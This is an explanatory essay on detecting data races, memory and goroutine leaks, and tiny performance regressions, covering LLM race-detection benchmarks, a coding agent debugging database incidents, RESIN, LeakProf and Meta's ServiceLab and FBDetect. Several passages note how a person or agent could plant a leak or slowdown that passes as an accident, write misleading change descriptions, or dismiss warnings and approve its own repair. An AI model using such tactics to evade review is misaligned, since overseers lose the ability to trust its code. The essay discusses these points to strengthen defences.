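Some races a detector reports may be harmless. Li, Yi and colleagues cite studies in which most data races were benign and needed no repair. Uber's outages show that other races are serious, and a detector's report doesn't indicate which kind it has found.

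### Language models that read the code

A language model can examine code that no test runs, so it could in principle find races that a detector misses. In *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs*, Jain and Purandare (2026) tested several models on small multithreaded programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. When the models could assume that every write becomes visible to all threads at once, GPT-5 was best at finding the bugs, followed by OpenAI's o1.

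Real processors can delay writes, so both threads in the earlier example with *x* and *y* can read 0. All the models struggled on 25 tiny programs that test such behaviour, though o1 did best. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs* (2025), found the same contrast in older models such as GPT-4o.

*DRPBench*, a benchmark from 2026, sets a stricter task with 1,003 programs from the same competition. Models must identify the variable and the lines involved in each of 549 data races. The best of 15 models, Gemini 3 with extra reasoning time, had an F1 score of 74.89%, which combines the share of real races it found with the share of its reports that were correct. If the two shares were equal, it would have found about 411 races and made about 138 false reports. Most models scored below 60%. They did worse when a shared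 variable appeared in many places, and when a program used its own synchronization method instead of a standard one. Newer models may well do better.

Longer programs are also harder for models to check. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether models could tell if programs had various faults, including data races. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models missed far more faults than on shorter programs, but still usually recognized correct programs as correct. A model that approved nearly everything would produce the same pattern, so a model's approval of a long program is weak evidence that the program has no race.

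### An agent that could not see the locks

Production systems are much longer than 400 lines, and their failures depend on what was happening at the time. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) followed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through eight database incidents in ten days. The incidents occurred in a system that sends marketing messages and has about 406,000 lines of code. Pinto worked at the company and directed the agent himself. Afterwards he compared the agent's transcripts with the history of code changes and releases.

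Five of the incidents depended on concurrency, and in all five the agent began with a wrong explanation or a fix that failed. In one, part of the system read a batch of database rows, and another part deleted some of them before the first could update them. The whole batch stopped before any message was sent. The agent first blamed an old problem with stored data and started searching in the wrong environment.

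The agent could read all the code, but it had only partial access to the running system. A person had to run its database queries, and by then the locks it was looking for were often gone. In one deadlock, the application's log cut off the message that would have identified the transactions waiting for each other. The full message was in the database server's log, which the agent could not read. In another incident, the agent had to write a small program to record the locks and release it to production to find out which query was blocking the others.

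Pinto found that a lack of access to production information hindered the agent in all five cases. It was the only obstacle in one case, and in the other four the agent also made a reasoning error. For instance, when messages were going out too slowly, the agent rejected six explanations before finding the cause, a limit in a configuration file it could have read at any time. The three incidents that didn't involve concurrency required no further access.

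Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did. The evidence for this is tentative because he classified the incidents alone and could not rerun them with better access or a different model. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weights DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus, and a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors. Pinto also cites Jain and Purandare's work as evidence that models reliably detect races when they can see the whole program. That claim seems too strong given the *DRPBench* scores.

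He mainly proposes a read-only way for agents to query production, a permanent record of locks and deadlocks, and a way to replay production traffic. These would also help human investigators, and the record would preserve evidence of a rare failure whether an accident or sabotage caused it.

Dr.Fix, the repair tool that Behrang and colleagues built at Uber, gives a language model the race detector's report, the relevant code and similar past repairs. Over 18 months it produced patches for 224 of 404 races, and developers accepted 193 of those patches after review. Review was still necessary because a patch can silence the detector without removing the fault. If a patch locks the shared counter once to load it and again to store it, no data race remains, but another thread can update the counter in between, and one of the updates is lost. The reviewer has to check that the lock is held for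 the whole addition.

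## Leaks in cloud services: failures that need long uptime

A program can leak in every run and still pass every test, because nothing goes wrong until it reaches a limit. Suppose a web service loses 200 bytes of memory with each request and handles 500 requests a second. It loses 100 kB a second, so a machine with 8 GB to spare runs out of memory after 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. A ten-minute test at full load leaks 60 MB, less than 1% of the spare memory, however often someone repeats it.

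### Measuring the slope

A tester can find this leak long before the memory runs out by measuring how fast memory use grows. The service leaks 6 MB a minute, so a straight line fitted to regular readings should rise at about that rate.

Noisier readings make the leak take longer to measure. Suppose each reading is typically off by 50 MB because the number of requests in progress varies. Ten readings, one a minute, give a slope with a typical error of 5.5 MB a minute, which is nearly as large as the leak. Thirty readings reduce the error to about 1.1 MB a minute, which makes the leak obvious more than 21 hours before a crash. A leak a hundred times slower would take 93 days to fill the memory, but about 11 hours of readings would reveal it just as clearly.

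This calculation assumes that the errors in successive readings are independent, but in a real service they often aren't. Traffic usually rises through the morning, so memory use measured from six until noon would grow even without a leak. A tester can avoid this by holding the load constant or by comparing the same hour on several days.

Caches, which keep data in memory for reuse, also grow after a program starts, but they should level off. In languages with a garbage collector, which periodically frees memory the program can no longer reach, memory use climbs between collections and then drops. Comparing the low points after each collection shows more clearly whether memory use is rising over time. OpenResty's *Memory Leak Detection in Production* adds that a program's memory allocator may keep freed memory for later use instead of returning it to the operating system, which can look like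 a leak from outside the program.

A cache isn't always easy to distinguish from a leak. OpenResty describes a cache of security certificates with such a large capacity that it almost never removed anything, so memory use grew with every new domain. The program could still reach all the certificates, so the garbage collector had to keep them. No tool can determine in general whether a program will ever use such an object again.

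### RESIN: looking for leaks across Azure

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, runs customers' virtual machines on physical machines that also run Microsoft's own software. *RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that has looked for leaks in that software on millions of machines since late 2018.

One of the leaks it caught came from a bug fix. A thread waited indefinitely for changes to a configuration file, which blocked restarts of the service, so the developers made it stop waiting after five seconds and try again. Each time around the loop, the program also asked the operating system for a new change notification, even if nothing had changed. That added up to 17,280 requests a day, and each one used a little more memory. The program's own memory use stayed low because the lost memory belonged to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The repair made the program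 send the request only after a real change. A reviewer would have seen a good reason for the original edit, and a planted leak of this kind would be very hard to distinguish from an accidental one.

RESIN looks for leaks in four steps:

1. A program on each machine records memory use every five minutes, separately for each process and each part of the kernel. RESIN combines the readings into hourly averages.
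2. For each software component, RESIN counts the machines on which it uses at least 50 MB, at least 100 MB, and so on through 20 sizes up to 50 GB.
3. It takes the last 15 days of each count and uses the first ten as a baseline. A count in the last five days is suspicious if it exceeds the baseline average by more than three standard deviations.
4. It then looks for individual processes whose memory use has kept rising, and opens a ticket for the team responsible.

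Counting the machines that exceed a memory threshold removes much of the noise from changing workloads. Suppose a component normally uses more than 200 MB on about 20 machines out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of four. A busy hour on one machine adds one to the count, while a faulty release may add dozens and push it past the limit of 32.

The baseline makes very slow leaks harder to detect. If a count rises steadily for all 15 days, the baseline includes much of the rise, so even without noise the count passes the limit only in the last one and a third days.

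In 14 months RESIN opened 564 tickets, and developers resolved 291 of them. Only seven of the resolved tickets were false alarms, typically because a new feature or setting needed more memory. Lou and colleagues found four leaks that RESIN had missed or that people had noticed first. Both counts are probably too low, because nobody checked all of the other 273 tickets and a leak counted as missed only if somebody else reported it. A missed leak too small to attract attention would not be counted.

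False alarms waste developers' time and make them slower to respond to the next ticket. About three months after deployment, the RESIN team raised the minimum size for an alert from 50 MB to 200 MB and required a higher severity score. This presumably reduced the number of alarms, but it also made small leaks less likely to trigger one. When the researchers applied four fixed limits on memory use to past data, all four produced more false alarms and missed more leaks than RESIN did.

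Developers also tended to postpone investigating a leak unless they had convincing evidence. RESIN therefore records which function calls allocated the memory that a suspicious process still holds, and compares successive records to see what has grown. Of 51 real leaks, 63% grew steadily, while most of the others grew in steps or occasional jumps. To capture uneven growth, RESIN can take a record every half hour and keep only the latest few until memory grows again. In 11 of 14 cases that the researchers followed closely, developers used the resulting report to find the cause.

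Unexpected virtual machine reboots caused by low memory fell by a factor of 41 between September 2020 and September 2021. Some of that improvement probably came from RESIN's automatic restarts, which free leaked memory without fixing the leak.

### Goroutine leaks at Uber

A goroutine leaks when it waits for something that can never happen. It keeps its memory, and everything it refers to, until the program ends. For example, a function may start ten goroutines and wait for each to send back a result. If the function returns at the first error, nothing receives the remaining results, and the goroutines trying to send them wait forever.

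*Unveiling and Vanquishing Goroutine Leaks in Enterprise Microservices* (Saioc, 2023) describes two tools that Uber uses to find these leaks. One of them, GoLeak, checks whether any goroutines remain at the end of a test. The test doesn't need to run for long, because one leftover goroutine is enough to reveal a leak. GoLeak found 857 leaks already in Uber's code and kept out about 260 new ones over a year.

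GoLeak can find a leak only if a test causes it, and some leaks also depend on timing. *Automated Dynamic Concurrency Analysis for Go* (Taheri and Gopalakrishnan, 2021) gives a simplified version of a bug in Docker, a system for packaging and running software. One goroutine repeatedly checks for a stop message and then briefly takes a lock. A second goroutine takes the same lock and holds it until the first receives its stop message. If the second takes the lock after the first has checked for the message but before the first takes the lock, each waits for the other forever. The main program can still finish without an error, so a test that checks only the result will pass.

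Each failure of an ordinary race may pass unnoticed and leave nothing behind, but these stuck goroutines accumulate, which gives a monitoring tool more time to find them. If one attempt in 4,000 fails and a service makes a million attempts a day, it gains 250 pairs of stuck goroutines daily.

LeakProf, Uber's tool for finding leaks in production, examines lists of waiting goroutines from running services and reports a line of code when at least 10,000 of them are waiting there. Developers acknowledged 24 of its 33 reports as leaks and fixed 21. The fixes made some services up to 34% faster and cut memory use by a factor of up to 9.2.

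Nine of the 33 reports (27%) were not acknowledged as leaks. A busy service can have thousands of goroutines waiting for good reasons, and LeakProf can't distinguish these from stuck ones by counting them. A lower threshold would find leaks earlier but would also send developers more reports about healthy code. In the Docker example, 250 stuck pairs a day would take 40 days to reach the threshold, even if they were all in one process.

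### Leak detection inside Go

Go's leak profile can now show that a particular goroutine is stuck, even if thousands more haven't accumulated. The profile was experimental in Go 1.26 and became generally available in Go 1.27, released on 19 August (Go, 2026). Saioc and Chabbi (2025) had suggested in *Proposal* that it be built on the garbage collector, which already traces what a program can reach in memory.

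Saioc (2026), in *Goroutine Leak Profiles*, explains the method:

1. Start with the goroutines that are not waiting on a lock, channel or similar object. These are live, meaning that they haven't leaked.
2. Trace everything in memory that the live goroutines can reach.
3. If a waiting goroutine depends on an object found in this way, count it as live too, because a live goroutine might still release it.
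4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more live goroutines turn up. Report the rest as leaked.

In the example with ten goroutines, the function has returned, so no live goroutine can reach the channel where the blocked goroutines are trying to send their results. The profile lists the blocked goroutines and the line where they are waiting.

This check produces few or no false alarms, and it can report a leak from a single leaked goroutine. Saioc suggests that a service could collect a profile every four hours, since a leaked goroutine stays leaked until the program ends. The check can slow garbage collection, and in the worst case the number of steps grows with the square of the number of goroutines.

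This precision means that the profile misses some leaks. If a goroutine waits on a channel that a global variable refers to, the profile counts the goroutine as live even if no code will ever use that channel again. The profile also misses goroutines waiting for files or network connections, and memory leaks that involve no stuck goroutine, such as the oversized certificate cache. A team still needs to watch total memory use and the number of goroutines. A clean profile is weak evidence that channels and locks in global variables cause no leaks, so a reviewer should check them with particular care.

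Go 1.25 also added synctest, a testing package that gives developers more control over the order of concurrent events. For a bug like Docker's, a test could arrange the harmful order and then use GoLeak to look for leftover goroutines.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

Timing errors, like memory leaks, can get worse with uptime. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery had failed to track the missile. According to the US General Accounting Office's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), it failed because a small timing error had grown over more than 100 hours of uptime.

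The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with 24 binary digits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost about one ten-millionth of a second per count. The computer used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, and the radar searched only the area around that point. As the error grew, this area moved away from the missile.

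| Hours of operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the search area. In a ten-minute test, the area would have moved by only about a metre, and the Patriot would have tracked its target normally.

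On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army office in charge of the Patriot's software received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours. Officials knew the system lost its target at 50%. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours. They did not do this calculation, because they assumed other users weren't running the system for eight hours or more at a time.

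They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the search area, but didn't say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

### Why restarts hide leaks

The Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place and then move. The error in its clock calculation stayed too small to matter during such short runs, but it became dangerous when the Army put Patriot batteries in permanent positions and left them running.

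A more ordinary reason cloud services restart often is that developers keep releasing new versions. If a team replaces the service from the first example every 12 hours, the leak never uses more than about 4.3 GB of the spare 8 GB. The service crashes the first time nobody releases anything for a day, perhaps over a holiday, and by then the change that introduced the leak may be months old.

Restarts also reset the count that a monitoring tool relies on. Uber redeploys many services every few days. A leak of 100 goroutines an hour takes 100 hours to reach LeakProf's threshold of 10,000, so if a service restarts every three days, the leak never exceeds 7,200 goroutines. A team can still detect such a leak by measuring how fast the goroutine count grows between restarts and comparing that rate across releases.

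Operators often restart a service because it is running out of memory, which restores the service but destroys the evidence of what filled the memory. RESIN delays a restart if it is recording, or about to record, a process's memory. In one of its cases, a service had been restarting every few days as its memory use climbed. The fault had existed since the first version but became noticeable only after the machines held more security certificates. After RESIN attached a report showing where the memory came from, developers confirmed and fixed the fault within three hours.

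Restarting one program can cause a leak in another. Another Azure program created firewall rules when it started and was supposed to delete them when it stopped. A separate bug kept crashing it before it could delete them, so each restart added more rules to the memory of the firewall process. The function RESIN identified had no bug, but RESIN's report led developers to check the rule lists, where they found the duplicates.

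### What a soak test adds and costs

A soak test runs software for hours or days under a realistic load to find faults that depend on uptime. The Army ran such a test on the Patriot only after the attack.

The simplest soak test runs until something fails, which takes 22 hours for the example service. At Uber's rate of change, a test that long would cover more than a thousand changes at once. Finding the responsible change by repeatedly halving the candidates would take about 11 more tests, or ten days. If the tester instead measured the slope of memory use for half an hour per test, the same search would take about five and a half hours.

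Testers can also make the failure come sooner. If the service loses memory with each request, ten times the traffic uses up its memory in just over two hours. More traffic would not have sped up the configuration-file leak, which depended on a five-second timer, or the Patriot's clock error. A tester could reveal the leak sooner by giving the program less memory, and the clock error by starting the clock as if the system had already been running for 100 hours.

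For a single change, such as one by a coding agent, a reviewer can run the old and new versions side by side under the same load and compare how fast their resource use grows. Changes in traffic affect both versions, so a difference in growth is easier to see. But the test has to include whatever triggers the leak, and long tests often leave out events that are routine in production. The developers of the service with the certificate leak said they had no test environment where it ran for a very long time while the underlying machines rebooted.

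## Slowdowns at Meta: measuring regressions of 0.005%

A leak gets easier to see the longer a program runs, but most performance regressions don't grow. To detect one, a tester has to compare the new version with the old one, and the difference may be much smaller than the normal variation between two runs of the same code. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, looks for slowdowns as small as 0.005% because it runs millions of servers. On its largest platform, which has more than half a million machines, a 0.005% increase in processor use takes up the capacity of about 25 of them.

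### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a tester runs a benchmark, a fixed piece of work for measuring speed, *n* times on each version and compares the two averages. Let *s* be the noise (the standard deviation of a single run) and *d* the slowdown. The difference between the averages has a typical error of *s*√(2/*n*).

A tester who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm treats a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 of these typical errors. If the true slowdown is exactly that large, the measured difference exceeds the limit only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the slowdown has to be larger by another 0.84 typical errors. This gives the number of runs that each version needs:

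*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (*s*/*d*)²

| Slowdown | Runs per version, 1% noise | Runs per version, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 392 |
| 0.1% | about 1,570 | about 39,200 |
| 0.01% | about 157,000 | about 3.9 million |
| 0.005% | about 627,000 | about 15.7 million |

At one minute per run, a test for a 0.01% slowdown with 1% noise takes 218 days of machine time. Small slowdowns are harder to test for than rare failures in that a slowdown ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs to detect, while a failure ten times rarer takes only ten times as many. The number of runs also grows with the square of the noise, so cutting the noise to a tenth cuts the runs needed to a hundredth.

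A 5% false-alarm rate is also too high for a team that tests every change, because few changes slow a program down. In *Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta*, Beller, Li and colleagues (2022) examined 457,226 changes to functions from June to November 2021 and classified 0.7% as regressions. At that rate, 1,000 changes include seven regressions, and a test with 80% power finds five or six of them. Of the 993 harmless changes, 2.5% appear slower by chance and 2.5% appear faster, so the test raises about 25 false alarms for slowdowns. About four out of five alarms are therefore false. But cutting the chance of a false alarm from 2.5% to 0.1% only doubles the number of runs needed.

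More runs don't reduce an error that affects every run in the same way. If the new version always runs on a machine that is 2% slower, a million runs will measure that 2% very precisely, and the tester will wrongly attribute the slowdown to the code.

### ServiceLab: the same requests on similar machines

In *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025), Meta's engineers describe two systems for finding slowdowns, one used before release and the other after. The first, ServiceLab, tests about a thousand services and machine-learning models. It records a sample of real user requests and replays them to the old and new versions of a service. Each comparison, called a trial, takes about an hour. FrontFaaS, the platform with half a million machines, runs PHP code from tens of thousands of developers. ServiceLab tests it for slowdowns as small as 0.01%,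 and an experiment there normally consists of 25 trials.

By the formula, 25 runs per version can reveal a 0.01% slowdown only if the noise is about 0.013% per run. Several features of the trials bring the noise down:

- Each trial averages many requests.
- Both versions receive the same requests at the same moment, so a burst of expensive requests affects both.
- ServiceLab discards the first 30 to 60 seconds or more, while the program is still warming up.
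- It replays only the kinds of request that the change affects, which makes the slowdown a larger share of what it measures.

The two sides of the comparison have to run at nearly the same time. In early versions of ServiceLab, one side could run slightly ahead of the other. Its requests made a shared database load data into fast memory, so the side running behind got the same data faster, which biased the comparison.

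Running 25 trials one after another on one machine would take more than a day, so ServiceLab runs them in parallel on many machines. Meta's engineers first kept a pool of nearly identical machines, but it became too expensive to maintain. They now borrow machines from the company's general supply, which contains more than 10,000 hardware models, and return the ones that don't match.

To learn which differences matter, Wang and colleagues analysed 21.5 million results from simple processor and memory benchmarks. A machine's full hardware model and its software version explained 89% of the variation in the processor results. The general type of server, the processor's design and the operating system's kernel version together explained 87%. The speed and manufacturer of the memory chips made almost no difference.

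A second set of 186,000 tests on real applications revealed two more factors. One was turbo mode, in which a processor temporarily raises its own speed. The other was the region of the data centre, because many applications read from databases in their own region, and database speed differs between regions. The simple benchmarks had missed both factors because they kept the processor constantly busy and used no database, which is a reason to test with realistic work.

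When machines matched on these factors and turbo mode was off, results varied about as much between machines (a median of 5.7%) as on a single machine (5.9%). In the worst 1% of cases, however, they varied more between machines, at 38% compared with 28% on a single machine. Matched machines can also still differ in ways that ServiceLab cannot select for in the cloud, such as the speed of the circuits around the processor cores, which can change a result by about 2%.

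### Testing the test

ServiceLab also compares identical copies of the same code, in what its developers call A/A tests. Any difference it finds there is a false alarm. Over two months, the median metric showed a statistically significant difference in 0.6% of these tests, which is very good. But for one metric in ten the rate was 40% or more. A developer who trusted a standard significance test on one of those metrics would find a "regression" in unchanged code almost every other time. (ServiceLab also requires a minimum size before it warns anyone, which these figures ignore.)

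No single statistical method worked for every service, so ServiceLab offers several. The most common one uses the past two weeks of A/A tests, which compare identical versions, and flags a new difference only if it falls outside the range of differences in those tests. Other methods use standard comparisons of averages, sometimes after removing or shrinking extreme values.

ServiceLab chooses among the methods by trying them on cases where the right answer is known. The A/A tests provide unchanged code. To create a slowdown, the compiler can insert one do-nothing instruction after every 100 ordinary ones, which adds 1% to the instruction count. ServiceLab then scores each method by how often it flags the unchanged code and how often it misses the artificial slowdown. More than half of the services that use this automatic choice switched methods at least once in 90 days, so the best method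 for a service may change within months.

### What ServiceLab catches and misses

Developers make more than 100,000 changes to FrontFaaS a month, too many to test them all. ServiceLab estimates the effect of each change from how often the changed function runs in production and how much processor time it takes, and tests only the 23% of changes with the largest estimated effect. The estimate depends on past behaviour, so it could be too low for a function that was rarely used before the change. How often a line runs can also be hard to see from the change itself. In an example from Beller and colleagues, a developer adds one call to a function that takes a moderate amount of processor time. The line looks harmless until the reader scrolls up and sees that it is inside a loop over all users.

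Over more than five years, ServiceLab flagged 5,560 FrontFaaS changes, or 0.3% of those it tested. Developers confirmed 3,173 of these as real, including 88 regressions they had expected. They rejected 823 as false alarms and gave no clear answer on the rest. Of the flags with a clear answer, 79.4% were correct.

Wang and colleagues estimate that ServiceLab missed 32% of regressions, based on 2,038 changes that ServiceLab hadn't flagged but that Meta's production monitoring later linked to slowdowns. The true share could be higher, since the count excludes slowdowns that neither system traced to a change. The 2,038 may also include changes that ServiceLab never tested, and the production system makes mistakes too.

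The most common reason for a miss was that the recorded requests were older than the feature under test. In one case, a developer of an advertising service added a call to a new classifier, which raised the service's total capacity use by 0.62%. Only some newer types of request needed the classifier, and the recording contained none of them. Race detectors have the same weakness, since they can't report a race in code that no test reaches.

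ServiceLab caught one regression that came from an ordinary mistake. A developer who didn't know C++ wrote a function that copied a large data structure each time it ran, which raised processor use by about 20%. Adding the word "const" to the function's parameter fixed the problem. A saboteur could leave the word out on purpose and claim not to know C++.

Developers can release a regression even after ServiceLab warns them about it. Wang and colleagues looked at 486 changes that both systems had flagged. In 482 cases, developers had seen ServiceLab's warning and released the change anyway. They were wrong to dismiss the warning in 262 of those cases, and the other 220 were false alarms. The sample leaves out developers who heeded the warning, so it doesn't measure how often people ignore ServiceLab. A person or agent who had planted a slowdown could also dismiss the warning, and it would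 look like a common mistake.

### FBDetect: measuring one function at a time

FBDetect, the second system, monitors services after release. It can't repeat an experiment or choose its machines, but it has far more data. On every server, a profiler occasionally records a stack trace, a list of the functions active at that instant. If a function appears in 8 out of 100 traces, it accounts for about 8% of the service's processor time, including the time of any functions it calls.

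This lets FBDetect look for a slowdown in each function separately. A slowdown of 0.005% is almost invisible in the processor use of a whole service. But if it comes from a function that normally uses 0.1% of the processor time, that function's share rises to 0.105%, a relative increase of 5%.

An increase of 0.005% of processor time is much easier to detect in a small function than in a large one. FrontFaaS collects about one trace per server per minute, or about 500,000 a minute. If the traces are independent and the tester already knows the function's old share of processor time accurately from several days of data, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.105% requires about 3.1 million traces, which takes six minutes. If the same 0.005% is added to a function that uses 10% of the processor time, the tester needs 282 million traces, which takes more than nine hours.

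Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a more general argument in *FBDetect*. If a program consists of *k* independent functions with equally variable processor use, each has 1/*k* of the program's variance, so measuring one function instead of the whole program shrinks the smallest detectable slowdown by a factor of √*k*. They estimate *k* at about 12,000 for FrontFaaS, which gives a factor of about 110. This is only a rough guide because, as they acknowledge, real functions are neither independent nor alike. In a simulation with 1,000 functions, measurements of one function from 50,000 servers revealed a slowdown that would have taken 50 million servers to detect in the program's total processor use.

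In practice, FBDetect takes hours to confirm a slowdown of 0.005% on FrontFaaS. It compares the latest four hours of data with the previous ten days, then uses another six hours to check that the change lasts. A separate check for slowdowns of 3% or more runs every half hour. Small slowdowns take longer to detect because they require more data. The six-minute estimate also assumed steady conditions, but production conditions change all the time, often for reasons unrelated to the code.

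### From 3.96 million shifts to 210 reports

FBDetect begins with change-point detection, which searches a series of measurements for the moment when their average changed. A common method keeps a running total of how far each reading is above or below the overall average. For the readings 50, 50, 50, 52, 52, 52, whose average is 51, the running total is −1, −2, −3, −2, −1, 0. It is furthest from zero after the third reading, so the method puts the change there. FBDetect then tests whether two separate averages fit the data significantly better than one.

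This works well when the data are steady apart from the change. At Meta, a server failure, maintenance work or a burst of traffic can shift the average for anything from seconds to hours, and these real shifts go away without a code change. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary change-point detection would have a false-positive rate of 99.7% in this environment. FBDetect therefore applies a series of filters, which gave these results for sudden changes on FrontFaaS over one month.

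| Step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Detect change points | 3,960,000 |
| Remove shifts that went away | 10,850 |
| Remove regular patterns, such as daily peaks | 8,460 |
| Remove changes below the size limit | 5,150 |
| Merge repeats from overlapping periods | 4,600 |
| Group functions that slowed down together | 1,120 |
| Remove the effects of moved code | 650 |
| Group with other metrics and earlier reports | 210 |

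The filter for temporary shifts took three attempts to get right. The first version looked for an equal drop after the rise, but it could mistake a brief dip after a real slowdown for a recovery. The second checked whether the values were falling back to their earlier level, but if the earlier data contained a spike, a real slowdown looked like a return to normal. The current version also converts the readings into about 20 levels and checks whether the pattern after the change resembles anything in the previous days, so that it can tell a new slowdown from an old spike.

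Because FBDetect measures functions separately, moved code can look like a slowdown. If a developer moves some work from function A to function B, B appears to slow down although the total hasn't changed. FBDetect therefore checks larger units, such as the functions that call B or the class that contains both, and drops the report if their total time hardly changed. Reports also need to be grouped, because a slow function adds time to every function that calls it, so a single fault can produce a long list of apparent regressions.

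A separate check looks for gradual increases over days, which a search for sudden changes would miss. It produced 12 more reports that month.

### How often FBDetect is wrong

FrontFaaS has about 800 regressions a year, with a median size of 0.048%. About a tenth of them are between 0.005% and 0.01%, and if undetected, these alone would have wasted around 4,000 servers.

In one month, FBDetect reported 217 regressions on the platform. Developers confirmed 49 as real and 21 as false alarms, 15 of which were moved code that the filter had missed. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether there had been a real slowdown, and took no action on 24. Among the reports with a clear answer, 30% were false. False alarms were no more common among reports of the smallest slowdowns, and reports of the largest ones were more likely to be false, perhaps because moving a big piece of code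 makes a function's resource use jump.

It is much harder to say how many regressions FBDetect misses. Wang and colleagues checked the four performance incidents that FrontFaaS recorded in 2023. FBDetect had reported two of them, but developers didn't act in time. In the third, nobody had connected the relevant metric to FBDetect, and the fourth was not caused by a code or configuration change. In three years of incidents across Meta, they found one that FBDetect had caused by filtering out a regression it misclassified as moved code. A large service ended up with an error rate of 0.015%.

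This is good evidence that FBDetect rarely misses a slowdown large enough to cause an incident. It is little evidence about slowdowns near 0.005%, because developers are unlikely to notice one that FBDetect misses. The paper's comparison with EGADS, an older detection tool from Yahoo, has a similar limitation, because the researchers took the real regressions from FBDetect's own reports and assumed that it had missed none. Among the EGADS methods with a tolerable number of false alarms, the best missed 84% of those regressions.

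FBDetect also depends on people to choose what it measures. Wang and colleagues studied 16 regressions in the way PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, prepares models for training. Users reported most of them before any monitoring tool detected them, because nobody was recording measures such as the preparation time on each processor. Meta has since started recording these measures.

### Finding the change responsible

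A release of FrontFaaS can contain hundreds or thousands of changes. To find the one that caused a slowdown, FBDetect lists the changes that went live just before the slowdown began and ranks them mainly by how much of it they can account for. Suppose a function's share of the stack traces rises from 9% to 14%, and the share containing both that function and functions modified by one change rises from 7% to 11%. That change can account for four of the five percentage points, or 80% of the increase.

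The ranking also uses how closely a change's description matches the details of the slowdown. This helps when an honest developer writes "loosening constraints" for a function that then becomes slower. The match is weaker evidence when the slowdown was planted, because the saboteur also wrote the description.

FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 regressions, and in 71 cases the right change was among its first three suggestions. Developers found the cause of only six more by hand, so about 63% of the reports were never traced to a particular change. Wang and colleagues examined 61 real regressions without a suggested cause and found that 28 had no single cause. Most of these came from new features spread over many changes, each adding a little. In 11 other cases, FBDetect had no record of the change responsible. The researchers reasonably don't count these as failures of the ranking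 method, but a reviewer who suspects sabotage needs to know who made the change, and FBDetect didn't identify that person in any of these cases.

The delay between writing code and running it makes the search harder. Meta's developers often release new code behind a switch that they turn on later by changing a configuration setting, so a slowdown may not begin until long after the code was reviewed. FBDetect therefore tries to match each switch to the functions that read it, though it can do this automatically only for common patterns.

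Meta combines the two systems for machine-learning training, where functions often show no clear increase. ServiceLab runs benchmarks continuously, FBDetect looks for a change in the results, and ServiceLab then narrows down the candidate changes by repeated halving. In one case, ServiceLab found the responsible change among 11,769 candidates with 25 tests in four and a half hours.

### AI agents that write the repair

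Meta has used machine learning on this problem for several years. Beller and colleagues built a model that read code changes and filtered out those unlikely to cause a slowdown, leaving other tools up to 43% fewer to search. AI agents now also investigate and repair regressions. In an April engineering post, Meta (2026) reported that FBDetect catches thousands of regressions a week across the company and that agents have cut investigation time from hours to minutes. According to daily.dev's *Capacity Efficiency at Meta*, a summary of the post, it fell from about ten hours to about 30 minutes.

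According to another summary, sysdesign-wiki's *Capacity Efficiency at Meta* (2026), the agent first looks up which functions slowed down and which change was responsible. It then applies advice that experienced engineers have written for that kind of regression, such as logging only a sample of events when extra logging caused the slowdown. Finally, it writes a fix and sends it to the author of the responsible change for review.

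Asking the original author to approve the repair is sensible for honest mistakes, because the author usually knows the code best, but in a case of sabotage it means asking the person or agent who planted the slowdown. A quick repair may also end the matter before anyone asks why the slow code was there. A second reviewer could check the repair, and a record of whose changes cause regressions would show whether one author's share is unusually high. Meta reports savings that include hundreds of megawatts of power, but these are its own figures and don't show how often the agents' repairs are correct.

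### What a smaller team can see

Most teams can't run a benchmark on thousands of machines, so the table applies the same formula to a team with one machine and a one-minute benchmark. It shows the smallest slowdown the team would detect 80% of the time.

| Machine time | Runs per version | With 1% noise | With 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 16 | 1% | 5% |
| One night (8 hours) | 240 | 0.26% | 1.3% |
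| One weekend (48 hours) | 1,440 | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| One year | 262,800 | 0.008% | 0.04% |

Even a year of testing isn't enough to detect a slowdown of 0.005%. Few teams need that precision, since a 0.005% slowdown across 16 servers uses less than a thousandth of one server's capacity. Most of Meta's own services are also tested much less precisely. Outside FrontFaaS, half of the ServiceLab setups with a percentage limit are set to detect only slowdowns of 5% or more, and the median experiment is a single trial.

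A team can get much more repeatable measurements by counting instructions instead of measuring time. The developers of SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs, use Cachegrind, a tool that simulates a processor and counts the instructions it runs. Its results agree to seven or more digits from run to run, while ordinary timings on their machines barely agree to one. This lets them measure improvements of 0.1% or 0.05%, and should reveal slowdowns of the same size.

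A user on the sqlite-users mailing list found that a command took 0.27 seconds on its own and 13.8 seconds under Cachegrind, about 50 times as long. At that rate, one run of each version under Cachegrind takes as long as about 100 ordinary runs. But with 1% noise, detecting a 0.05% slowdown by timing takes about 63,000 runs of each version, so counting instructions with Cachegrind is still more than a thousand times faster.

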